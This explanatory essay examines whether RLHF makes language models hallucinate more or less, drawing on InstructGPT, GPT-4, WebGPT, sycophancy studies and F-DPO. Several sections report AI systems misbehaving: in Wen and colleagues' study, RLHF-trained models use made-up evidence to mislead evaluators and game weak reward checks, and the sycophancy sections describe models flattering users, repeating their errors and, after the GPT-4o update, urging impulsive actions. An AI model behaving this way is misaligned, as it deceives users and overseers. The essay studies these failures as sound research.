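The published evidence can make RLHF look good or bad, depending on which model it is compared with. A comparison with a base model includes the effects of the SFT that came before RLHF, and a comparison with an older product also includes the effects of a larger model and newer training data. The most informative test is to ask one model the same questions just before and just after RLHF. The best-known results come from models built between 2021 and 2023, so they are evidence about the method but weak evidence of how often a 2026 model makes things up.

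### InstructGPT with and without the reward

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers on closed-domain tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3, its base model. GPT-3 is a weak baseline because it wasn't trained to follow instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it responds with similar requests, such as one to explain gravity. A model that treats "summarize this" as text to continue will probably add things that aren't in the source, so some of the improvement could come from InstructGPT learning what the task is.

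OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the company's announcement of January 2022, also gives results for a model with SFT but no RLHF. They combine three model sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain answers with made-up information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA, a test of popular falsehoods (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

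On closed-domain tasks, SFT accounts for the whole improvement, and the model with RLHF made things up more than twice as often as the one without. The rate without RLHF was 7.8%, while the rate for InstructGPT was 21% according to the paper and 17.2% according to the announcement. Neither document explains why the two InstructGPT figures differ. One commenter on Goldberg's essay claimed that SFT came out ahead only for the largest model. If the three sizes count equally in these averages, SFT would have to lead by at least 28 percentage points at the largest size for that to be true, which is possible but seems unlikely.

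Several writers have treated this result as a general finding about RLHF. *How RLHF Preference Model Tuning Works* (2023), for example, cites the InstructGPT study to support the claim that RLHF often worsens hallucinations. One study can't show that this happens often, and even the narrower claim that RLHF worsened InstructGPT's hallucinations has problems.

The main problem with comparing the SFT-only model to the RLHF model is that RLHF started from a different SFT model. The SFT-only model had trained on the contractors' example answers 16 times, while the version that entered reinforcement learning had trained on them only twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. The announcement gives no hallucination rate for that version. If it made things up in, say, 20% of its answers before RLHF, then RLHF helped slightly, and the SFT-only model did better because of its extra SFT.

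Answer length may also matter. Contractors marked whether each answer contained made-up information, so a longer answer had more chances to be marked as containing some. In a separate test of toxic language, the SFT-only model was the least toxic but also the least preferred, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that its answers may have been very short or degenerate. They don't offer this explanation for the hallucination results, but it could apply there too.

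In later work, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) similarly report that the usual sequence of SFT and reinforcement learning fails to make models more accurate and often leads to more false facts. They attribute this partly to SFT on facts that are new to the model, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and partly to rewards that favour longer and more detailed answers. If each claim in an answer independently has a 90% chance of being true, an answer with five claims is entirely true 59% of the time, and one with ten claims 35% of the time. A reward for detail can therefore increase the number of false statements that readers meet, even if each claim is no less likely to be true.

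InstructGPT's contractors preferred its answers overall to those of the SFT-only model. The training had worked as designed, since the reward model learned from overall preferences and the instructions put helpfulness first. But the contractors' preferences weren't a good guide to whether an answer stayed within its source.

The hallucination figure also leaves out most of what people used the model for. It covers summarization, closed-domain question answering and extraction, which made up 8.7% of the prompts in the reward model's data. Open questions, which made up another 12.4%, are the most likely to produce an invented reference, but the study reports no comparable rate for them.

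RLHF also made the model worse at SQuADv2 and DROP, two reading tests that require answers from a supplied passage. In SQuADv2, the model should reply "Not in background" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reduced the decline, though the final model still trailed GPT-3 on both tests. Ouyang and colleagues also tried strengthening the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from its starting point. On the smallest model, even 100 times the normal penalty did not restore the scores, so the penalty evidently doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its accuracy.

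### Popular myths and made-up experts

TruthfulQA points the other way. It contains 817 short questions that invite a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer can be true without being informative, as "I have no comment" is, so the test reports both the share of true answers and the share that are true and informative. Ouyang and colleagues used automatic judges to score these for three kinds of prompt. One gave the model six sample questions with answers. Another told it to avoid common myths and to say "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. The third combined the two. For the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, the results were:

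| Prompt | Measure | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample questions | True | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| | True and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| Instruction | True | 57.0% | 66.5% | 81.5% |
| | True and informative | 22.6% | 25.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | True | 43.8% | 85.2% | 61.0% |
| | True and informative | 24.2% | 20.6% | 31.5% |

With the sample questions alone, SFT made answers true more often, but nearly half of those true answers gave no useful information. InstructGPT did much better on both measures. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the reward stage improved truthfulness, though the caveat about the different SFT versions also applies here.

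Part of the result reverses under the last prompt, where 61.0% of InstructGPT's answers were true, against 85.2% for the SFT-only model, which mostly gave true but uninformative replies. Ouyang and colleagues also trained a version of InstructGPT without the pretraining text. Under the same prompt, 94.4% of its answers were true, and 58.8% were both true and informative. So the pretraining text that protected the reading scores seems to have made the model less truthful on this test. One plausible reason is that ordinary web text repeats many of the myths in the test, although Ouyang and colleagues didn't examine this.

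In human evaluations on TruthfulQA, the larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3 models of the same size, but the smallest did slightly worse.

TruthfulQA tests errors that RLHF is well suited to correct. If a model was trained on a lot of text about heart attacks, that text probably includes both the myth and the correction, and reviewers can often tell which answer is right. These errors resemble the sporadic ones in the worked example. A high score doesn't show that the model will stop inventing references, because there it may have no correct answer for RLHF to make more likely.

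RLHF can also change the form of an error. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 wrote that eating socks gives a taste of enlightenment, which few readers would believe. InstructGPT wrote that some experts think eating a sock helps the brain leave its meditative state, offered other theories, and added that no hard scientific evidence supports them. InstructGPT made up the experts, and the caution about evidence makes them sound more credible. The researchers picked this prompt to illustrate a weakness, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

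The InstructGPT paper suggests that the model had little opportunity to learn to reject false premises because few training prompts contained them. It also suggests that the reward model may have learned to favour hedging in general because contractors were told to reward humility. For example, when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Correcting a model so that it sounds uncertain does not necessarily teach it when uncertainty is appropriate.

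### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT, but the score improved greatly after RLHF. For example, the finished model correctly answered that you can teach an old dog new tricks, rather than choosing the familiar saying that you can't. It still missed some details. When asked to identify an American guitarist named Elvis whose father was an actor, it chose Elvis Presley instead of the correct answer, Elvis Perkins.

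This comparison is within one model, so differences in size and pretraining can't explain the gain. But it doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT, because OpenAI also used supervised examples in post-training and withheld most details of the method.

The model may also have trained on the test. OpenAI states in a footnote that it did not check the RLHF data for contamination with TruthfulQA, so that data could have included test questions or close copies. TruthfulQA had been public since 2021, and OpenAI's reward data included ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as not factual. A user who tried a TruthfulQA question on ChatGPT and flagged the answer could have unknowingly added the question to that data. OpenAI did check its pretraining data against other benchmarks, and found that it had accidentally included parts of one called BIG-bench. This shows that a careful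 developer can contaminate its training data by accident, though not that the TruthfulQA gain came from memorization.

RLHF made no difference, on average, to GPT-4's scores on multiple-choice questions from a range of academic and professional exams, and OpenAI concludes that the model's exam performance comes mainly from pretraining. This fits the TruthfulQA result if RLHF taught GPT-4 to choose facts over familiar falsehoods without adding many new facts. InstructGPT's training also suggests that RLHF adds little knowledge. SFT and reinforcement learning for the largest model together used less than 2% of the computing power used for pretraining, and OpenAI described the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

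### Why a more accurate model can be less well calibrated

OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to answer options with how often those options were correct. The average gap between the two was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 after post-training.

OpenAI doesn't explain the change, but the formula for the end point of RLHF suggests one way it could happen. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 70% and 30% to two possible answers, and the likelier one is correct 70% of the time. The reward model has no better information, so it scores the likelier answer +1 and the other −1. With β at 0.5, the formula raises the likelier answer's probability from 70% to 99%. The model is now badly overconfident, because that answer is still correct only 70% of the time.

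However, training does make the answers more accurate. When the original model picks between the two answers at random according to its probabilities, it is right 58% of the time. After training, it nearly always gives the more likely answer and is right almost 70% of the time. An accuracy test would show this improvement but not the damage to calibration.

The damage matters to anyone who uses a model's consistency to catch errors, as Kalai and colleagues did by asking each question twice. In this example, two answers from the original model would disagree 42% of the time, giving the check many chances to catch a mistake. RLHF would have made many sporadic errors systematic, so two answers from the trained model would disagree less than 2% of the time, even though 30% of its answers are wrong.

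These figures concern the probabilities the model assigns to its options, which chatbot users don't normally see. A model can also express confidence in words, and GPT-4's MMLU result doesn't show whether this confidence became less reliable. The result also covers only one model, and other post-training methods could have a different effect.

### The claim that RLHF cut GPT-4's errors by 40%

On its GPT-4 page, OpenAI describes the model as ["40% more likely to produce factual responses than GPT‑3.5"](S9) on internal evaluations. This figure is widely repeated as evidence that RLHF reduced GPT-4's factual errors by 40%, but OpenAI was comparing two products, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

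 OpenAI makes no comparison there between GPT-4 with and without RLHF.

Tech Wire Asia's *Open AI's GPT-4 is more reliable and creative than its predecessor* quotes slightly different wording from the launch, in which GPT-4 "scores 40% higher" than the latest GPT-3.5 on adversarial factuality tests. The technical report gives a lead of 19 percentage points, averaged over nine such tests. The two figures are consistent if GPT-3.5 scored about 47.5% and GPT-4 about 66.5% on the same tests. The share of wrong answers would then have fallen from 52.5% to 33.5%, a reduction of about 36%. So "40% fewer errors" slightly misstates OpenAI's result, even as a comparison of the two products.

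OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 doesn't show that RLHF reduced factual errors. The company had also used RLHF on its earlier GPT models, and the GPT-3.5 versions in the test were versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT-4 page mentions more human feedback, but also more data and computation, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The system card's results have the same limitation. It reports that GPT-4 scored 19 points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones.

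The claim also appears in Longterm Wiki's *Reducing Hallucinations in AI-Generated Wiki Content*. In a 2026 source check, a language model compared one of the article's footnotes with the page it cites. According to the check, the cited page attributes a 40% reduction in GPT-4's factual errors to RLHF, and the footnote is partly supported. This kind of check can establish that a citation matches its source, but it won't catch a mistake in the source, so a reviewer would have to trace the number back to OpenAI.

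An outside test from the same month seems to contradict OpenAI's figure. Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023) describes the test, which was run by NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites. NewsGuard used leading prompts based on 100 false narratives. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI tool prone to spreading misinformation than GPT-3.5* (2023), GPT-4 produced all 100 narratives, with fewer disclaimers than GPT-3.5, which produced 80.

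The two results are compatible because NewsGuard measured whether a model would write a falsehood on request. A model that follows instructions better could do worse on that test while making fewer mistakes of its own. Neither result isolates the effect of RLHF, since each compares two products that differ in many ways.

### When reviewers can see the evidence

In some older experiments, people could check the answers against an image or a source, which is closer to the situation of a reviewer with a correction record. In *RLHF-V* (2023), Yu, Yao and colleagues worked with a model that answers questions about images. Annotators rewrote only the passages that the image contradicted, so each original answer and its correction formed a preference pair that differed only where the original was wrong.

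The researchers then trained the model with a variant of DPO that gives extra weight to the corrected passages. In place of the usual log probability of an answer, it uses

score(y) = (1/N) × [ Σ_unchanged log p(y_i) + w × Σ_corrected log p(y_i) ]

Here p(y_i) is the probability of each token given the image, the question and the text before it. The weight w is greater than 1, and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus w times the number of corrected ones. If an annotator changes "two dogs" to "three dogs" in a description, the word "three" counts for more in training than the words around it.

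Training on about 1,400 annotated examples cut the base model's hallucination rate by 34.8%. This did better than a rival method that used 10,000 examples and had annotators compare whole answers. This is good evidence that precise corrections can be more useful than a larger number of rankings. But the annotators could settle each question by looking at the picture. For an open-domain error such as the missing Russell article, most of the work is finding the evidence, which this experiment did not test.

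*WebGPT* (2021), by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI, gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser to answer open-ended questions. The model first learned to search by imitating people, and it had to collect passages to support its answers. Reviewers who could see those passages then compared answers with each other, and the researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons.

The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and used the reward model to choose one. People preferred its choice to an answer from the imitation-only model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward. These comparisons are useful because both methods start from the imitation-only model, but they measure overall preference and don't show how the number of factual errors changed. Choosing among 64 answers also did not change the language model's weights, so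 without the reward model it would have gone on making the same mistakes.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model trained to support its answers with exact quotations. Reviewers judged 80% of its answers high quality on a set of factual questions people had typed into Google, and 67% on a set of Reddit questions that called for longer explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of questions on which it was least certain, these shares rose to 90% and 80%.

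Those figures describe the finished system, so they don't show how much RLHF contributed. The researchers also warn that a claim can have a supporting quotation and still be false, as their results on TruthfulQA showed. This limitation is serious for misattributions, because many websites credit famous lines to the wrong people, and a system could accurately quote one of those sites.

### Comparisons between current models

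Newer tests, like the 40% claim, don't separate the effect of RLHF from other differences between models. For example, the 26 models in the biomedical reference test by Topaz and colleagues differ in size, pretraining data and post-training. The test can still help a publisher choose a model.

A developer could measure RLHF's effect on factual errors by comparing the model with a copy saved just before RLHF, using the same questions and no search. The developer would need to count wrong answers, abstentions and claims per answer, because a model can lower its error rate by saying less. If the developer also used automatic fact checks as a reward, they would need a third version, trained with the fact checks but without human feedback, to separate the two effects.

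## What happens when reviewers miss the error?

A reviewer who doesn't notice that a reference is invented may prefer the answer that contains it, because that answer looks more complete. The reward model then learns to score such answers highly, and training makes them more common.

Reviewers' random mistakes do less harm than mistakes that mostly favour the same kind of answer, because the random ones favour each answer about equally often and tend to cancel out over many comparisons.

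### How a missed error earns a reward

Suppose two answers to the map question both name Korzybski, but one says it has no source and the other cites an invented article. Reviewers who notice that the article is invented choose the honest answer 95% of the time, while those who miss it choose the answer with the article 80% of the time. If m is the share of reviewers who miss it, the answer with the article wins 0.05 + 0.75m of the comparisons. The table assumes that the model cites the invented article in 30% of its answers before training and gives the honest answer in the rest, and it uses the same formula as before for the end point of RLHF.

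| Reviewers who miss the invention | Comparisons the invented reference wins | Its reward minus the honest answer's | Share of answers with the invention after training, β = 0.5 | Same, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | −1.39 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 35% | −0.62 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 65% | +0.62 | 60% | 99.5% |

Training makes the fabrication less common below 60%, even though many reviewers miss it, but more common above 60%, because the careful reviewers are outvoted. Hiring more reviewers of the same kind wouldn't help, because the reward model would only learn the same 65% more precisely.

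The last column shows that stronger training, with a weaker KL penalty, turns a modest majority for the wrong answer into near certainty. This is an extreme case of reward over-optimization, in which answers get worse while their scores keep rising. Answers usually improve at first, because the model fixes faults that reviewers notice, and get worse later as it exploits faults they miss.

Long answers make errors easier to miss. A reviewer who has time to look up three claims would miss a false one 40% of the time in an answer with five claims, and 80% of the time in an answer with fifteen. The break-even point in the table lies between these two rates. Lin and colleagues attribute some false facts to rewards for long answers. Their alternative, FLAME, takes factuality into account in both SFT and DPO, and they report more factual answers with no loss in how well the model follows instructions.

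### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much the tone of a text affects whether reviewers find its errors. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The models had hidden instructions to be assertive in some texts and cautious in others. Crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) marked errors in 1,500 texts, and the researchers checked 300 of these themselves. The table gives the share of texts that each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals to answer.

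| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in the assertive texts as in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers marked errors less than a third as often in the assertive texts as in the cautious ones. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' marks would favour the less accurate style. If every text the crowdworkers marked did contain an error, they missed about 91% of the faulty assertive texts and 43% of the faulty cautious ones.

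The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they received £0.60 for each pair of texts, and median earnings were above £13 an hour, which suggests that most spent less than three minutes on a pair. The researchers acknowledge that their own count isn't neutral, since they knew what they were testing. Still, this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

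In a separate experiment with 900 texts, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and another gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because the scorers hadn't noticed many of them. Either way, a model trained on these scores would do better to guess than to abstain, the same incentive Kalai and colleagues found in accuracy benchmarks.

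Assertive texts also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that the tone raised the scores, because people may also hear good answers as more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in many other ways.

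### Wrong answers that persuade people

Hosking and colleagues didn't train a model on the crowdworkers' judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judged a model's answers less accurately after RLHF than before it. In a reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, a different model wrote code, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

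For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they simulated a hurried reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, the real evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

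| Task and reward | Rise in answers that evaluators approved | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the answers were correct. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, evaluators made the wrong judgement 42.9% of the time before RLHF and 58.5% afterwards, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, since each question had two options.

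The reading model made up evidence both before and after training. The earlier fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, so evaluators could spot them, but the later ones looked more like real support. In one case the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

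In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems in the code behind these experiments. During training, the software cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could earn more reward only by making its arguments more convincing. Wen told the critics that the reward model had no passage because the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full text either, but those judges had other aids.

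The critics then reran the reading task with the general reward model, full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. This doesn't fit their claim that the missing text alone caused that pattern. The newer model or the reasoning step may also have mattered. They retested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

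Given this critique, the original study is weak evidence about how ordinary RLHF affects a model's honesty. It is more useful as an example of what can happen when the reward depends on an argument rather than the source. A reviewer who rates a reference without looking it up creates much the same situation.

### Agreeing with the user

An answer can also win approval by repeating what the user already believes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 15 famous poems that five AI assistants could all attribute correctly. Each of 300 prompts credited one of the poems to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the misattribution without correcting it. For example, when a user credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, an assistant discussed it as Plath's.

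The assistants also gave up correct answers under mild pressure. When the researchers replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. A reviewer who tests an answer by challenging the model therefore learns very little about whether the answer was wrong.

To find out whether human judgements encourage this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the reviewer's choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of that choice. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points on average,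 and reviewers also favoured truthful answers.

The effect was larger when the false answer was persuasive. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write replies that agreed with them, choosing the most convincing of 4,096 attempts for each. They then used the reward model behind Claude 2 to compare these with truthful replies. It scored the false reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the truthful reply usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the false one still did 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

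This suggests that people who write corrections should include the reason. "Korzybski, not Russell" may score lower than a well-written falsehood, while an answer that mentions Korzybski's 1933 book has a better chance of scoring higher. The experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the correction's length.

A small change to the reward model's input also helped. The researchers added a request for truthful answers, and an agreement to give them, before each conversation the model scored. When picking the best of several answers, the modified model chose less sycophantic ones than the unmodified model, but neither came close to a judge that always preferred the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, the unmodified model's pick from 4,096 mostly sycophantic answers was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge.

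Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to repeat users' misattributions and to adjust its feedback to their tastes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose among a different model's answers, the chosen answers repeated fewer misattributions. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can't be the only cause.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of models from five families at different training stages. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version did. When the objection named another answer, most of the post-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Post-training includes SFT, so this result doesn't show that RLHF is the cause.

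How users see this behaviour is also uncertain. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy doesn't measure whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. A user might welcome an answer that a researcher would consider faulty, and reward it with a thumbs-up.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

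The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, changed the model's memory of past chats, and included more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

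OpenAI's tests before launch didn't catch the problem, and none of them tested for sycophancy. The company gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward was training the model to improve. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the user data looked good.

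Afterwards, in May 2025, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user data looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress. The announcement can't show how well OpenAI kept these commitments.

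OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may work for flattery, which people can tire of, but it would do less about an invented reference, because a user who never looks it up can stay satisfied with it indefinitely. OpenAI didn't report whether the update increased factual errors, so the case is evidence about agreeableness and only indirectly about accuracy.

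### Giving reviewers sources and time

Reviewers who miss errors because they can't check them need access to the evidence and enough time to use it. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour, but the evaluators had only three minutes. They used all of that time and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, so lack of effort probably wasn't the main problem. Even before RLHF, they were wrong about four times in ten. The correct answers came from other people who had read the same passages without a time limit.

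If a careful comparison takes 15 minutes instead of 3, a fixed budget buys a fifth as many. Judging by the invented calculation, this can still be worthwhile. If 80% of hurried reviewers miss the fabrication, more hurried comparisons only confirm the wrong winner, whereas a smaller number of careful ones could reverse the result.

Asking reviewers about specific errors before asking for an overall score can also help, and it takes little extra effort. When Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers do this, the overall score reflected nearly every type of error more closely. But asking about errors separately can produce false alarms. When the researchers showed crowdworkers answers to a different prompt, the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them, even though these answers were off-topic but no less accurate. The crowdworkers seem to have let their low opinion of an answer affect how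 they judged its facts. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, examples and trained annotators would reduce this effect but not remove it.

### Critiques written by a model

A reviewer with enough time may still not know where to look. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained with RLHF to point out possible mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. People preferred its critiques to those of human contractors in 63% of cases for code with naturally occurring errors. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated as flawless.

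CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to mark a correct answer as wrong. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. This is a good reason to show the critique to a person instead of turning it directly into a label.

We know less about how well such help would work against errors that training has made persuasive. Wen and colleagues note that most research on AI assistance for reviewers doesn't test it on subtle, misleading errors. Reported errors are also easier to check in code than in references. A reviewer can run a program to see whether a reported bug is real, but after a warning that an article seems invented, the reviewer still has to search for it.

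### Relabeling pairs by factuality

Sometimes the error is already in the preference data, as when an annotator prefers a confident answer that Australia's capital is Sydney to the single word "Canberra". *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) presents F-DPO, a method meant to repair such pairs before training. It labels each answer 0 if it is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. If the preferred answer is labelled 1 and the rejected one 0, the method swaps them.

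F-DPO also changes the DPO loss for pairs in which only the rejected answer contains a hallucination:

loss = −log σ( β × (m − λ × Δh) )

Here m is the same difference of log ratios as in the standard DPO loss, and it measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. Δh is 1 if the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one isn't, and 0 if the labels match. In standard DPO, a pair's effect on the model is already at half its maximum strength at the start of training, when m is 0. When Δh is 1 and λ is 100, the value in the main experiments, the effect doesn't fall to half until m reaches 100. These pairs therefore affect the model strongly for much longer than pairs that differ only in style.

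The researchers started from a public dataset of about 80,000 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the factuality labels, and a language model wrote extra false versions of correct answers. After the researchers balanced the different kinds of pair, 45,000 pairs remained. They trained seven open models that had already had some post-training, and GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for factuality from 0 to 10. The table gives the share of answers that scored below 5, which the researchers call the hallucination rate.

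| Model | Before | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models, as one would expect if the original preferences sometimes favoured false answers. F-DPO did better than standard DPO in all seven and improved on the starting model in six. It made Gemma-2-2B worse, contrary to the abstract's claim of consistent improvement.

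For Qwen2.5-14B, swapping the mislabeled pairs reduced the rate under standard DPO from 8.0% to 3.6%. Changing only the loss reduced it to 3.2%, and doing both reduced it to 0.8%. For Qwen3-8B, swapping alone reduced the rate only from 30.2% to 28.0%.

GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and judged the results, so a model could improve its score by learning that judge's mistakes. On a sample of answers, the judge's scores correlated with human ones at 0.8, which is reassuring, but the training labels and the scores could still share errors. The gain was smaller on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which are scored without the judge. Qwen2.5-14B chose the correct answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

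The method can introduce its own errors. If GPT-4o-mini wrongly labels a true answer as a hallucination, the swap can reverse a correct human preference, and the modified loss then gives the mistake extra weight. An answer with one wrong date also gets the same label as one that is false throughout. Qwen3-8B became slightly less helpful as its hallucination rate fell.

A developer with complete correction records could take the labels from the reviewers' final decisions instead of another model. In record 0417, the original answer would get a 1 and the corrected answer a 0, so the pair would already be in the right order. The records would be most useful when both answers in an ordinary comparison are false. F-DPO leaves such a pair unchanged and trains the model to prefer one false answer over the other, but a reviewer can replace one of them with a verified answer.

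## Can the reward check facts directly?

A reward model that learns from reviewers' choices also learns from the errors they miss. To avoid this, a developer can have a program check the facts in each answer and base the reward on the result. The checker is usually another language model, which compares the answer with a verified answer or with documents from a search. People still decide what counts as an error, how much to penalize it and which sources to trust, but they no longer judge every answer. They also have to test the checker, because training rewards the language model for exploiting the checker's mistakes.

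### Preference pairs without reviewers

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early version of this idea that kept DPO and replaced only the reviewers. It scored the claims in a long answer either by comparing them with reference texts or by using the model's own confidence in each claim. Either way, the answer with the higher average score became the preferred one in a pair. Scoring by confidence needs no documents, but it can't correct a systematic error, because a model that is confident Russell wrote the line about the map would score that mistake above the correct answer.

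Lin and colleagues did this the first way by having a model write ten biographies of each person, scoring each biography for factual accuracy, and pairing them in all 45 possible combinations, leaving out ties. But the better biography in a pair can still contain false sentences, and DPO may make those sentences more likely too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) therefore trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

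The gains from such pairs can be small. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) retested the document-based method on a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. The model's score rose from 33.1% to 35.5% on TruthfulQA and from 1.9% to 2.5% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, but fell from 11.2% to 10.3% on a Chinese version of SimpleQA. This may be because the pairs come from answers the model gave before training, while the newer methods check fresh answers as the model changes.

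### When answering pays

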